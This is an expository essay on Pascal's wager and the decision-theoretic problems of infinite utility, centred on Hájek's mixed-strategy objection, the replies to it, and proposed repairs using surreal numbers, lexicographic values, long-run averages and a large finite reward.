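# Infinite utilities and the mixed-strategy objection to Pascal's wager

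## Pascal's argument and the arithmetic of infinite utility

Pascal's wager is an argument for taking up a religious life. It appears under the heading "Infinite—nothing" (section 233 in W. F. Trotter's English translation) in *Pensées*, Blaise Pascal's notes towards a defence of Christianity, left unfinished when he died in 1662. Older arguments for religion tried to prove that God exists. Pascal thinks reason cannot settle that question, but argues that belief is still the best bet because the possible reward is infinite and the stake is finite, so even a small chance of the reward outweighs whatever a believer gives up. Most critics have disputed his assumptions. In *Waging War on Pascal's Wager* (2003), the philosopher Alan Hájek, developing points by Richard Jeffrey and Antony Duff, granted the assumptions but disputed the inference, because the same arithmetic also gives an infinite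 expectation to other strategies, such as tossing a coin to decide. Both the argument and the objection depend on the result of multiplying infinity by a probability.

### The argument

Pascal's text is a draft, full of erasures and afterthoughts, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* finds several separate arguments in it. Pascal builds the famous one in steps. He first imagines a game with even odds in which a player stakes one life to win two, and then one to win three. At three, he thinks, it would be imprudent to refuse. He then replaces the three lives with an eternity of happiness. The even odds no longer matter, because he needs only some chance of gain against "a finite number of chances of loss".

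Pascal writes that "you must wager. It is not optional." When the unbeliever protests that he cannot believe at will, Pascal tells him to do what believers do, taking holy water and having masses said, and let belief follow. Hájek therefore takes "wagering for God" to mean adopting a way of life meant to lead to lasting belief, and keeping to it until death. Wagering against God means not doing this, so there are only two acts to compare.

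Modern authors present the choice in a decision table. The rows are acts, the columns are ways the world might be, and each cell gives the outcome's utility, a number for how much the agent values it. The labels below are Hájek's, and the numbers are only an example.

| | God exists (p = 1/10) | God does not exist (1 − p = 9/10) |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f2 = 5 |
| Wager against God | f1 = 0 | f3 = 10 |

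Here p is the agent's probability that God exists, and f1, f2 and f3 can be any finite numbers. In the example, a religious life is half as good as a worldly one if there is no God, so wagering for God has a downside. Some readers would replace f1 with −∞ to represent damnation. Hájek keeps it finite because Pascal writes that God's justice to the outcast is "less vast" than his mercy towards the elect.

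The argument needs two more assumptions. The first is that a rational person gives God's existence a positive probability that is not infinitesimal (that is, not smaller than every positive real number). The second is that a rational person performs the act with the greatest expected utility, when there is one. The conclusion is that a rational person must wager for God. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, so anyone who rejects the conclusion of a valid argument must also reject a premise.

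An agent follows a pure strategy by performing one of the listed acts outright, and a mixed strategy by using a chance event, such as a coin toss, to choose between them. A decision table has no rows for mixed strategies because decision theorists can calculate their expected utilities from the existing rows.

### Expected utility

An act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, use the example of a bet on a fair coin that pays $10 on heads and costs $1 on tails. For someone who values every dollar equally, taking the bet has an expected utility of (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −1) = 4.5 and declining has an expected utility of 0, so such a person should take it.

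Pascal wrote that a gambler's stake is fair when its ratio to the possible gain equals the ratio of the chances of winning to the chances of losing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* derives the modern formula from this rule. If a ticket pays W with probability P, its fair price is P × W. For example, suppose a ticket pays $12 with probability 1/4. At a price of $3, the buyer risks $3 to gain $9, and 3 to 9 is the same ratio as 1/4 to 3/4. The price also equals the ticket's expected value, 1/4 × $12.

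Applied to the wager, the rule gives:

- Wager for God: (1/10 × ∞) + (9/10 × 5) = ∞
- Wager against God: (1/10 × 0) + (9/10 × 10) = 9

Infinity is greater than 9, so wagering for God has the higher expected utility. For someone who thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that God exists, the expected utility would be 9.99999 for wagering against God and still ∞ for wagering for God.

If salvation had a finite value, wagering for God would have the higher expectation only when p exceeded some threshold. For a value of 100, the threshold is 1/21, so a person who put the chance at one in fifty should decline. A value of 1,000 lowers the threshold to 1/201, and a value of a million lowers it to about one in 200,000. If the value is infinite, any positive real probability is enough.

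The argument was attractive largely because its infinite prize lets Pascal drop his earlier assumption of an even chance that God exists, which the philosopher Ian Hacking called "a monstrous premiss". The same reasoning then applies to someone who is almost sure God does not exist and to someone who is undecided. The sizes of the finite utilities do not matter either, so a reader who sets f3 at 10,000 because they value worldly pleasures highly gets the same answer.

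### How infinity adds and multiplies

The calculation treats ∞ as something one can add and multiply, and that takes rules. The simplest come from the extended real numbers, which are the ordinary real numbers with ∞ and −∞ added at the two ends. Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, considers this the setting that best reflects Pascal's intuitions. Four of its rules matter here:

- ∞ + r = ∞, for every real number r
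- ∞ × r = ∞, for every positive real number r
- 0 × ∞ = 0
- ∞ − ∞ has no value

The wager depends on the first two rules. A tenth of infinity is infinity, and infinity plus 4.5 is still infinity. Hájek calls these properties reflexivity under multiplication by positive finite numbers and reflexivity under addition.

The third rule is a convention, and a sensible one here, since an outcome with no chance of happening should add nothing to an act's value. It is also why the argument needs a positive p. For a strict atheist with p = 0, wagering for God in the example has expectation (0 × ∞) + (1 × 5) = 5, while wagering against has 10, so wagering against is better.

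The fourth rule leaves ∞ − ∞ undefined because giving it a value while keeping the usual laws of algebra would imply that 1 = 0. Since ∞ + 1 = ∞, subtracting ∞ from both sides would give that result. An act that carries some chance of infinite reward and some chance of infinite punishment therefore has no expected utility. We also cannot compare two infinite prospects by subtracting one from the other.

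In some other number systems, infinities differ in size and half of an infinite number is smaller than the whole, but Pascal's remarks fit the extended reals better. Early in the section he writes that "Unity joined to infinity adds nothing to it", or in modern notation, ∞ + 1 = ∞. He compares this to adding a foot to an infinite length, and concludes that an infinite number can be neither odd nor even, because adding one does not change its nature.

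The other remark concerns the prize: "If you gain, you gain all". Pascal's French is *si vous gagnez vous gagnez tout*, and Hájek notes that "everything" would translate *tout* just as well. He takes Pascal to mean that salvation is the best thing possible for a person. On this reading the two remarks support each other, since if adding one unit could increase the utility of salvation, there would be something better to win. But the remark about unity concerns number and length, and Pascal makes it before he mentions any bet, so applying it to the value of salvation is an interpretation. "You gain all" is firmer evidence because it describes what the winner gets.

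### Salvation, a dollar and nothing

Some decision theorists object to the ∞ in the table, whatever rules are used to handle it. They start by asking why a rational person should maximize expected utility. The standard answer is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If a person's preferences among gambles obey certain axioms, one can assign a real number to every outcome so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Maximizing expected utility then just means choosing what one most prefers.

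One of the axioms, continuity, requires that if someone prefers A to B and B to C, they find some gamble between A and C exactly as good as B. Finite utilities satisfy this requirement. For example, if A is worth a million, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0, then a one-in-a-million chance of A, with C otherwise, is worth exactly 1, the same as B.

Now let A be salvation, B a dollar and C nothing, the case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notes.

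1. The agent prefers salvation to $1 and $1 to nothing. The utilities are ∞, 1 and 0.
2. By continuity there must be some probability x at which a gamble on salvation is worth exactly a dollar: (x × ∞) + ((1 − x) × 0) = 1.
3. If x is greater than 0, however slightly, the left-hand side is ∞, and the agent prefers the gamble.
4. If x is 0, the left-hand side is 0, and the agent prefers the dollar.
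5. No other values of x remain, so no such gamble exists.

Hájek and Jackson imagine a dial that controls the probability of salvation. As the agent turns it down, the gamble remains better than a dollar at every probability above zero and becomes worse only at zero.

Bartha shows that the axiom of better chances fails along with continuity. Under this axiom, when two gambles offer the same two prizes, one should prefer the gamble with the higher probability of the better prize. Yet a 0.99 chance of salvation and a 0.01 chance both have an expected utility of ∞. Jordan (1998), in *Pascal's wager revisited*, adopts the decision theorist Edward McClennen's point that an agent with infinite utilities must violate either this axiom or the rule of maximizing expected utility.

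Jeffrey, who wrote *The Logic of Decision*, therefore placed the wager "outside the scope" of his theory. McClennen turned the same facts into an objection to the argument itself. Pascal's argument requires both an infinite utility and the rule of maximizing expected utility, but the usual justification for that rule assumes preferences that no one with an infinite utility can have. Herzberg (2011), in *Hyperreal Expected Utilities and Pascal's Wager*, agrees that the classical theorem cannot justify the rule here and that a defender of Pascal needs a new theorem.

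The common long-run defence of the rule also fails for Pascal's wager. On this defence, maximizing expectation pays off over many bets because average winnings tend towards the expected value. But the strong law of large numbers, the usual basis for this claim, assumes a finite expectation, and nobody can repeat Pascal's choice thousands of times. Jordan advises Pascal's defenders to give up infinite utility and argue from a finite reward.

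Hájek and Roy Sorensen, in separate papers of the 1990s, answered that rationality does not require continuity. Hájek (2004), in *In Memory of Richard Jeffrey*, contrasts it with transitivity, the axiom that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. Transitivity is pretty clearly a requirement of rationality, while continuity looks more like a technical condition that ensures real numbers can represent the preferences. This seems right as far as it goes. A person who would not trade the slightest chance of heaven for a dollar has an extreme preference, but it is hard to say what mistake they are making.

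The reply is much weaker as a defence of the position as a whole. Preferring a 99 per cent chance of a prize to a 1 per cent chance of the same prize seems as basic as transitivity, and few people would call it a technicality. Hájek himself allows that one might see a kind of incoherence in being indifferent between a prize and a one-in-a-trillion chance of it, since someone with that attitude would let a bookmaker cut the chance again and again without complaint. Without continuity, the theorem that supports maximizing expected utility also no longer applies, and the reply offers no replacement.

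### Infinite expectations from finite prizes

Striking ∞ from the table would not rid decision theory of infinite expectations. In the St. Petersburg game, a puzzle from the early eighteenth century, a player tosses a fair coin until it first lands heads. Heads on the first toss pays $2, on the second $4, on the third $8, and so on, doubling each time. The probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so each possible ending adds exactly one dollar to the expected value:

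(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + ... = 1 + 1 + 1 + ... = ∞

Every prize in the game is finite, but someone who values each dollar equally and maximizes expected utility should pay any finite fee to play. Hájek and Jackson suggest that most people would not pay more than $20.

Jeffrey answered that anyone who offers the St. Petersburg game is a liar, because no bank holds that much money. Hájek points out that decision theory uses the agent's own opinion of the offer. If the agent gives even a one-in-a-trillion probability to its being genuine, the expectation is a trillionth of infinity, which is infinity. *Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) also finds a problem with St. Petersburg preferences, but does not attribute it to infinite utilities. It argues that people with these preferences cannot give the game any value that an actual outcome could have. If so, the paradox alone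 is no reason to reject the ∞ in Pascal's table, where salvation is an outcome.

Pascal's remark about unity also applies to the game. Hájek imagines a "Moscow" version that pays a dollar more at every stage. Anyone should prefer to play the Moscow version, but the two games have the same expected value, because ∞ + 1 = ∞.

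## The mixed-strategy objection and the dispute over trying again

The objection grew out of the failure of the better-chances axiom. In a passage that Hájek quotes from the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983), Jeffrey noted that an agent should strongly prefer a .99 chance of heaven to a .01 chance, yet the theory ranks both equally, at the top. This is awkward for anyone who uses infinite utilities and worse for Pascal, because an agent who dislikes the religious life can look for a less unpleasant act that still offers a small chance of heaven.

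In the three-page paper *Pascal's Wager and Infinite Utilities* (1986), Duff observed that whatever a person does, there is still some chance that they will come to believe in God. Multiplying that chance by the probability that God exists and by the infinite value of believing gives an infinite result. Duff concluded that "every course of action has an infinite expected value".

Hájek agrees with almost all of this and builds on it. His paper makes a modest claim and a strong one. The modest claim is that, by Pascal's standard, letting a coin decide whether to wager for God is as good as wagering for God outright. The strong claim is that, by the same standard, every act is as good. The modest claim needs far fewer assumptions, and Hájek thinks it is enough to refute Pascal's argument.

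### Letting a coin decide

In the running example, wagering against God has an expected utility of 9. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin, wagers for God if it lands heads and wagers against God if it lands tails. The expected utility of this strategy is:

(1/2 × ∞) + (1/2 × 9) = ∞

Anything with a positive chance of leading to a religious life could replace the coin. If q is that chance, the expected utility is (q × ∞) + ((1 − q) × 9), which is infinite for every real q above zero. Hájek's examples include a die, a lottery ticket and a meteor that quantum-tunnels through a mountain.

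| Strategy | q | Chance of salvation (q × 1/10) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for God outright | 1 | 1 in 10 | ∞ |
| Wager for God if a coin lands heads | 1/2 | 1 in 20 | ∞ |
| Wager for God if a die lands 6 | 1/6 | 1 in 60 | ∞ |
| Wager for God if one ticket in a million wins | 1/1,000,000 | 1 in 10 million | ∞ |
| Wager against God outright | 0 | 0 | 9 |

Mixed strategies do not cause this trouble when utilities are finite. If salvation were worth 1,000, wagering for God would have an expected utility of 104.5 and the coin toss 56.75, halfway between 104.5 and 9. A mixture of two acts with finite expected utilities is never better than the better act, and equals it only if the two acts are equally good. Someone looking for the best act can therefore ignore mixtures. But if salvation has infinite utility, as Pascal assumes, the coin toss has the same expected utility as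 wagering for God, because half of ∞ is still ∞.

Several acts now tie for the greatest expected utility, so maximizing it does not require wagering for God, and Pascal's conclusion does not follow. An agent might still pick the religious life arbitrarily from the tied strategies, but Hájek points out that this would hardly count as taking Pascal's advice. George Schlesinger proposed breaking the tie by choosing the act that makes salvation most probable, but Pascal does not state that rule, and adding it produces a different argument.

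Even under the modest claim, Pascal's premises rule out wagering against God outright because, as Hájek and Jackson note, doing so has only a finite expectation. An unbeliever who accepts those premises must at least buy the lottery ticket.

### Every act as a gamble

According to the strong claim, an agent doesn't even need to adopt a mixed strategy to get infinite expected utility. Suppose the agent ignores the question and goes for a beer. People who ignore religion sometimes take it up later, so the agent should give some probability to ending up as a wagerer for God. If that probability is one in a million, going for a beer has infinite expected utility, just as the lottery strategy does. Hájek extends this to people who do all they can to avoid wagering for God, for instance by practising devil worship, since their efforts might fail.

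Duff treated it as a fact that no course of action rules out belief. But expected utilities are calculated from the agent's own probabilities, and an agent might feel certain of never converting. To cover such agents, Hájek adds regularity, the requirement that only impossible propositions get probability 0. A future conversion is logically possible, so a regular agent must give it a positive probability.

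Philosophers have defended regularity in two main ways. One defence is that a probability of 0 is dogmatic, because under the usual rules for revising beliefs no later evidence can raise it. The other, due to Abner Shimony, uses a bet that costs someone $100 if they ever convert and pays nothing if they do not. Someone who gives probability 0 to their ever converting calculates the bet's expected cost as zero, so they should be willing to accept it even though they could lose money and cannot win any.

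Pascal's defenders also have a reason to favor regularity. If God's existence is possible, regularity gives them the premise that a rational person assigns it a positive probability. They would then also have to accept a positive probability that the beer drinker converts.

Not everyone accepts the requirement. A fair coin tossed forever could land heads every time, yet no positive real number is small enough to be the probability of that. Many philosophers respond by allowing probabilities to be hyperreal numbers, which include infinitesimals. Easwaran, in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, argues that this view results from two mistakes. Hyperreal probabilities would be of doubtful use for the wager anyway, because the rule that ∞ × r = ∞ covers positive real numbers, so an infinitesimal chance of conversion would not obviously give the beer an infinite expectation.

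Hájek himself calls the appeal to regularity "overkill". He needs only that the agent gives conversion a positive probability, for whatever reason. That seems a better basis for the objection. Adults do convert, sometimes after years of hostility to religion, and a person who puts their own chance of converting at exactly zero ignores such cases.

If every act has infinite expected utility, then all decisions are equally good and, in Hájek's words, "all practical reasoning turns out to be useless". He treats this as a *reductio*, rejecting either decision theory or the naive use of ∞ within it because it leads to an absurd conclusion. Duff had suggested that the problem might be trying to capture infinity with probability at all. Hájek disagrees and thinks a better account of infinite utility could avoid the tie between acts.

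The problem could also affect people who reject the wager, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "Pascal's Revenge". Suppose a sceptic thinks there is one chance in a thousand that Pascal has described their situation correctly. If he has, every act has infinite expected utility. A thousandth of infinity is still infinity, so every act has infinite expected utility for the sceptic too. If the sceptic also gives some probability to an infinite punishment, the sums become ∞ − ∞, and no act has an expected utility. The sceptic can avoid this by giving Pascal's assumptions probability 0 or by refusing to reason with ∞, but not by merely doubting the assumptions.

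### An invalid argument or an incomplete table

A defender of Pascal might say that the objection disputes a premise, because the table lists two acts and the critic has added more. *Infinity in Pascal's Wager* takes this view. It locates the mistake in the assumption that only two acts are available, when "fail to wager for God" covers many different acts, including tossing a coin.

Hájek replies in a note that this is how decision tables normally work, and that the mixed strategies "come for free" with the pure ones. Nobody could list them all, because there are uncountably many, one for every value of q between 0 and 1. On this view the table was complete, and the critic has only worked out what it implies. Hájek admits that it may not matter much whether the argument is invalid or has a false premise, since it fails either way. He has kept to his diagnosis of invalidity, however, and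 in *The (In)validity of Pascal's Wager* (2018) he concluded, more radically, that all three versions of the wager in Pascal's text are invalid.

The standard practice he appeals to is not fully settled. Game theorists regularly use mixed strategies, often for players who need to be unpredictable to an opponent, but it is less clear whether a lone agent ever has good reason to act at random. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, examines several justifications for doing so and finds that each is hard to accept without difficult consequences. The objection, however, requires only that an agent can randomize and that Pascal's rule ranks doing so as highly as wagering for God, not that randomizing is a good idea.

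Hájek's own definitions give some support to the view that the table is at fault. He says that anyone who does not embark on the religious life at the time of decision wagers against God at that time. Someone who reaches for a coin or goes for a beer has not yet embarked on it, so both should fall under "wager against God". The table has only finite utilities in that row, although both people have some chance of salvation. Hájek acknowledges a version of this problem when he presumes that Pascal would allow someone who wagers against God now to wager for God later and still receive the infinite reward, and he accepts that a fuller table would be more complicated. So the beer drinker's infinite expectation comes partly from a possibility that the table omits. The coin toss is a better case for invalidity, because one can treat it as a way of choosing between the two rows already in the table.

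### When the coin lands tails

Suppose the agent tosses the coin and it lands tails. Monton (2011), in *Mixed Strategies Can’t Evade Pascal’s Wager*, grants that there is "nothing technically wrong" with the objection up to this point. But the agent is now an unbeliever with no prospect of the infinite reward, as before the toss. If Pascal's reasoning made the first toss rational, it makes a second one rational too.

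After tails, the agent can wager for God outright, toss again, or give up and wager against God. The first two options have an expected utility of ∞, and the third has 9. Someone who maximizes expected utility may toss again as often as they like but must never give up. With a fair coin, the probability of getting tails every time shrinks towards zero as the tosses continue, and with probability 1 the coin lands heads after finitely many tosses. The same holds for any fixed die. An agent who rolls a six-sided die until it lands on 6 has about a 16 per cent chance of still waiting after 10 rolls and about a 0.01 per cent chance after 50.

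A lottery takes longer, since an agent with a one-in-a-million chance in each weekly draw would need more than 13,000 years for an even chance of winning. Monton accepts that nobody may be able to repeat the gamble fast enough in practice. But he argues that the agent can see where the process leads, and should skip the rolling and wager for God at once.

Hájek had anticipated part of this in a note to his paper. He observes that a good strategy can have a disappointing result, since fire insurance is sensible even if the house never burns down. He also says that the agent's expectation does not change when the coin lands tails, because "you still enjoy infinite expectation whatever you do next". Monton thinks this is a mistake, because an agent who learns how the coin landed should recalculate. For example, a ticket with a 10 per cent chance of winning $500 has an expected value of $50 before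 the draw and nothing once it has lost.

Monton is right if the only options are those in Pascal's table and mixtures of them. Wagering against God outright is worth 9 after tails, even if the toss had infinite expectation beforehand. But Hájek's phrase "whatever you do next" relies on the strong claim. If every act carries some chance of later conversion, then so does giving up, and its expectation is still infinite. The lottery ticket is a poor comparison in that case, because a losing ticket has no later chance of winning. The two philosophers make different assumptions about what an unbeliever might do later.

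Monton's last step also needs more than the rule of maximizing expected utility. At every stage, rolling again and wagering outright have the same infinite expectation, so the rule never requires the agent to stop rolling and wager. Monton relies instead on the idea that there is no point in going through a process whose end one already knows. That is plausible for a process that takes a second, but much less so for one that takes 13,000 years, during which the agent could live and die without leading a religious life.

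### Dice with ever more sides

Robertson (2012) replied that an agent can keep rolling without being certain to end up wagering for God. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of the proposal, the agent rolls a 4-sided die, then a 9-sided die, then a 16-sided die, and so on, with (n + 1)² sides on the nth roll. The agent wagers for God if one particular side comes up. Every roll has a positive chance of success and therefore infinite expected utility, so the agent never breaks Pascal's rule.

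The chances of failing on the successive rolls are 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on. Multiplied together, they give the chance of failing every time:

- After one roll: 3/4
- After two rolls: 3/4 × 8/9 = 2/3
- After three rolls: 2/3 × 15/16 = 5/8
- After n rolls: (n + 2) / (2n + 2)

The general formula holds because a die with k² sides fails with probability 1 − 1/k², which equals (k − 1)/k × (k + 1)/k. Almost everything cancels when we multiply the terms for k = 2, 3, 4 and so on, and the result approaches 1/2 as n grows. The table compares this agent's chance of still not having wagered for God with that of an agent who keeps rolling the same 4-sided die.

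| Rolls so far | Same 4-sided die | Dice with 4, 9, 16, ... sides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 42% | 62.5% |
| 9 | 7.5% | 55% |
| 99 | less than one in a trillion | 50.5% |

An agent who wants a better chance of never wagering for God can start further along the sequence of dice. If the first die has 100 sides and the next 121, the chance is 9/10. If the first has 10,000 sides, the chance is 99/100.

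Easwaran and Monton (2012) answered that Robertson's sequence need not last forever. If the agent spends half a minute on the first roll, a quarter of a minute on the second, and half as long on each later roll as on the one before, the whole sequence takes only a minute. An agent who has failed every time then faces the same choice as before, and by Monton's argument should roll again. Easwaran and Monton prove that if an agent uses a mixed strategy at uncountably many times, with a positive chance of success each time, then with probability 1 the agent wagers for God at one of them.

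This result is less surprising once the uncountably many times are grouped by their chance of success: at least 1/2, between 1/3 and 1/2, between 1/4 and 1/3, and so on. There are only countably many groups, so at least one must contain infinitely many of the times, or the total would be countable. If every roll in that group has, say, at least a 1/1,000 chance of success, and the rolls are independent, the probability that they all fail is zero. Robertson's sequence avoids this because it is countable and only finitely many of its rolls have a chance of success above any given level.

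According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Easwaran and Monton concede that no one could roll a die uncountably many times. They hold that a real person should do what an idealized version of themselves, able to make all the rolls, would end up doing.

This reply is hard to accept. Someone who rolls one of Robertson's dice every day for 50 years makes about 18,000 rolls and has a slightly better than even chance of never wagering for God. It is hard to see why that person should give up that chance because a being with unlimited speed would not have it. A mixed strategy requires only a coin and a decision to abide by the toss, whereas the reply requires an agent with abilities no one has and a principle that everyone else should do what that agent would end up doing.

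The reply also assumes that the agent can reopen the question after every failure. Suppose instead the agent could hand the decision to a guardian who tosses a fair coin once and holds them to the outcome for life. Handing over the decision has infinite expected utility and leaves the agent no further choices. The guardian could equally run the whole of Robertson's sequence, which also leads to the religious life with probability 1/2. Few people have such a guardian, but Pascal's rule gives no reason to prefer wagering outright to using one.

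### Waiting, and believing without trying

Monton points out two cases that his argument does not cover. In one, the agent decides to remain an unbeliever for 50 years and then believe. The agent may well die first, but any positive chance of surviving and carrying out the plan gives it infinite expected utility. Unlike a coin toss, which is settled quickly and forces the agent to recalculate, the plan has no such moment, and Monton says its expected utility does not change during the 50 years. The agent can choose any delay that they give themselves some chance of surviving.

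When the time is up, the agent could apparently plan to wait another year, and then another. The plan has infinite expected utility only if the agent gives some probability to carrying it out, so a person certain of always postponing could not count on the reward. But few people are certain of that about themselves, and even a slight chance of keeping the resolution makes the expected utility infinite.

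The other case concerns people who cannot believe at will and can only try to believe. Trying has infinite expected utility if it might succeed, but so does not trying if belief might come anyway, as Duff had argued. Monton accepts that his paper gives such people no incentive to try, so his defence of the wager covers only agents who can choose whether to believe.

The unbeliever in Pascal's dialogue cannot believe at will, but one could restate Monton's argument in terms of the religious practices Pascal recommends, which a person can choose to take up. Even then, a person who declines them today may take them up next year without having planned to, and that possibility is enough to give declining an infinite expectation.

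## Hájek's four repaired versions and his dilemma

The coin toss has the same expectation as wagering outright because half of ∞ is still ∞, so an obvious remedy is to give salvation a value that shrinks when halved. Hájek tries four such values and sets two requirements for them. The first, overriding utility, is that salvation outweighs every other utility in the table, so that the exact probability of God's existence does not matter. He thinks an argument without this feature would be a different one, not a repair of Pascal's. The second, distinguishable expectations, is that a smaller chance of ending up wagering for God means a smaller expectation.

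These requirements pull against each other, since ∞ overrides everything else only because probabilities make no difference to it.

### Surreal numbers

The mathematician John Conway's surreal numbers include infinite numbers that obey ordinary arithmetic. Conway builds them in stages. Each new number consists of two sets of earlier numbers, a left set and a right set, and lies between them. If both sets are empty, the number is 0. The number 1 has 0 on the left and nothing on the right, and −1 has the reverse. After infinitely many stages, the construction produces ω (omega), which has 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on to its left and nothing to its right, and is larger than every real number. The same stage produces the infinitesimal 1/ω, which has 0 on its left and 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on to its right.

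Later stages add ω + 1, ω − 1, ω/2, √ω and ω². Hájek prefers this system to Georg Cantor's older theory of infinite numbers, which has numbers larger than ω but no infinite numbers smaller than it. Repairing the wager requires infinite numbers smaller than ω, because a 1/2 chance of ω has to be worth less than ω.

| | God exists (p = 1/10) | God does not exist (9/10) |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ω | 5 |
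| Wager against God | 0 | 10 |

- Wager for God: ω/10 + 4.5
- Toss a coin: ½ × (ω/10 + 4.5) + ½ × 9 = ω/20 + 6.75
- Wager against God: 9

The coin toss has the larger finite part, but wagering outright is better by ω/20 − 2.25, which is infinite. Going for a beer with a one-in-a-million chance of later conversion is worth about ω/10,000,000 + 9. This is also infinite, so nearly everything a person does still has an infinite expectation. Hájek thinks a defender of Pascal could accept this because the acts are now ranked in the right order.

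Infinite hyperreal numbers would also work. McClennen complains that no theorem supports maximizing expected utility here, and Herzberg answers by proving a hyperreal version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, with a weaker continuity axiom that allows infinitesimal probabilities. This removes the puzzle about salvation and the dollar, because if salvation is worth ω and a dollar is worth 1, a 1/ω chance of salvation is worth exactly a dollar.

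### Infinitesimal probabilities

Unfortunately for Pascal, the same arithmetic gives sceptics a way out. The philosopher Graham Oppy suggested that someone might give God's existence an infinitesimal probability. Suppose that p is 1/ω:

- Wager for God: (1/ω × ω) + (1 − 1/ω) × 5 = 6 − 5/ω
- Wager against God: (1/ω × 0) + (1 − 1/ω) × 10 = 10 − 10/ω

The infinitesimal probability cancels the infinite reward, so wagering for God has an expected utility of about 6. Wagering against God is better, at about 10. Some infinitesimals are too large to cancel the reward. If p is 1/√ω, the chance of salvation contributes √ω to the expected utility, which is still infinite.

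In the running example, wagering for God is better when p exceeds 5/(ω + 5). The threshold for a finite reward has the same form, with the reward in place of ω. Wenmackers (2018), in *Do Infinitesimal Probabilities Neutralize the Infinite Utility in Pascal's Wager?*, draws this analogy between hyperreal and finite wagers. Whether either kind of wager succeeds depends on the probability and the reward together.

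One reason to adopt an infinitesimal probability is that there are infinitely many possible gods, each with different conditions for salvation. Someone with no reason to favor any of them might give each the same infinitesimal probability. *Infinity in Pascal's Wager* adds that anyone who accepts a utility too large to increase has little reason to reject a probability too small to reduce.

Pascal may have anticipated this problem. He says there is no time to hesitate where "there is not an infinity of chances of loss against that of gain", which Hájek reads as excluding infinitesimal probabilities. But Pascal must then show that rationality forbids every infinitesimal probability as well as zero, which is harder to defend than forbidding zero alone. The problem is smaller in practice. Hájek doubts that anyone really has an infinitesimal degree of belief in God, and most people who say there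 is "almost no chance" probably mean a small real number.

### Earthly and heavenly value

In another repair, Hájek writes the value of each outcome as a pair, with earthly value first and heavenly value second. Salvation has one unit of heavenly value and every other outcome has none. Any gain in heavenly value, however small, outranks any gain in earthly value, so earthly value matters only when two acts tie in heavenly value. This ordering is called lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match.

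The table assumes that a religious life has an earthly value of 5 whether or not God exists.

| | God exists (p = 1/10) | God does not exist (9/10) |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | (5, 1) | (5, 0) |
| Wager against God | (0, 0) | (10, 0) |

- Wager for God: (5, 0.1)
- Toss a coin: (7, 0.05)
- Wager against God: (9, 0)

Wagering for God has the lowest earthly expectation and still comes first, because 0.1 is the largest heavenly part. On the surreal scale, a small enough chance of heaven equals some amount of worldly happiness, but here even an infinitesimal chance outranks any amount. If p is 1/ω, wagering for God has a heavenly expectation of 1/ω, which is still greater than zero. Hájek thinks this version comes closest to vindicating another remark of Pascal's, that one should bet even with "an infinity of chances, of which one only would be for you".

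However, continuity fails again, because no chance of heaven is exactly as good as a dollar. An agent with these preferences would also accept a lifetime of misery to raise the chance of heaven by a billionth. Some of Pascal's contemporaries might not have objected to this. Hájek quotes Antoine Arnauld, who wrote that eternity and salvation "cannot be equaled by any temporal advantage".

### Finite happiness that lasts for ever

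Pascal promises "an infinity of infinitely happy life". Hájek considers a heaven in which each moment is finitely happy but the moments never end. For someone who does not discount the future, the total happiness is infinite even if each moment is only mildly happy, so we cannot use totals to distinguish a good eternity from a mediocre one.

Hájek borrows a rule from the philosopher Peter Vallentyne, under which one act is better than another if its running total of utility is greater at every moment after some point. A bottomless glass of cognac worth 2 units an hour therefore beats a bottomless cup of coffee worth 1. But the rule only ranks the acts, and calculating an expected utility requires numbers to multiply by probabilities. So Hájek uses the long-run average, which is the value that the total utility up to time *t*, divided by *t*, approaches as *t* grows. The cognac averages 2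 and the coffee 1.

If salvation brings 1 unit of value a year forever, its average is 1 a year. A worldly life with a total value of 10, followed by nothing, averages 0.1 a year after 100 years and 0.001 after 10,000, and the average approaches 0 as time goes on.

| | God exists (p = 1/10) | God does not exist (9/10) |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | 1 | 0 |
| Wager against God | 0 | 0 |

Wagering for God has an expectation of 0.1, the coin toss 0.05 and wagering against God 0. Infinitesimal probabilities again cause no problem, because every worldly outcome has a utility of exactly zero.

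That last feature seems to me a defect, although Hájek does not count it as one. For a strict atheist with p = 0, every act has an average of 0, which gives no reason to prefer a worldly life worth 10 to a religious one worth 5. The two-part ordering avoids this by using earthly value to break the tie.

### A large finite reward

The simplest repair makes the reward finite. Hájek considers everyone, past, present or future, who gives God's existence a positive, non-infinitesimal probability. The human race will not last for ever, so this group is finite and someone in it assigns the lowest probability. A reward large enough to persuade that person will persuade all the others.

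Suppose the lowest probability is one in a million. Using the example's other utilities, the reward f must satisfy:

(f × 0.000001) + (5 × 0.999999) > 10 × 0.999999

So f must be greater than 4,999,995. The table uses 5,000,000.

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | 5,000,000 | 5 |
| Wager against God | 0 | 10 |

For the most sceptical person, wagering for God is worth 9.999995, slightly more than the 9.99999 for wagering against. For someone with p = 1/10, wagering for God is worth 500,004.5, the coin toss 250,006.75, and wagering against 9. Oddly, a large finite reward gives people a reason to wager outright rather than toss a coin, but an infinite reward does not.

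Jordan had already recommended a finite wager but thought it would fail to persuade roughly the least confident third of atheists. Hájek replies that how many atheists it would persuade depends on the size of the reward, which Jordan never specifies.

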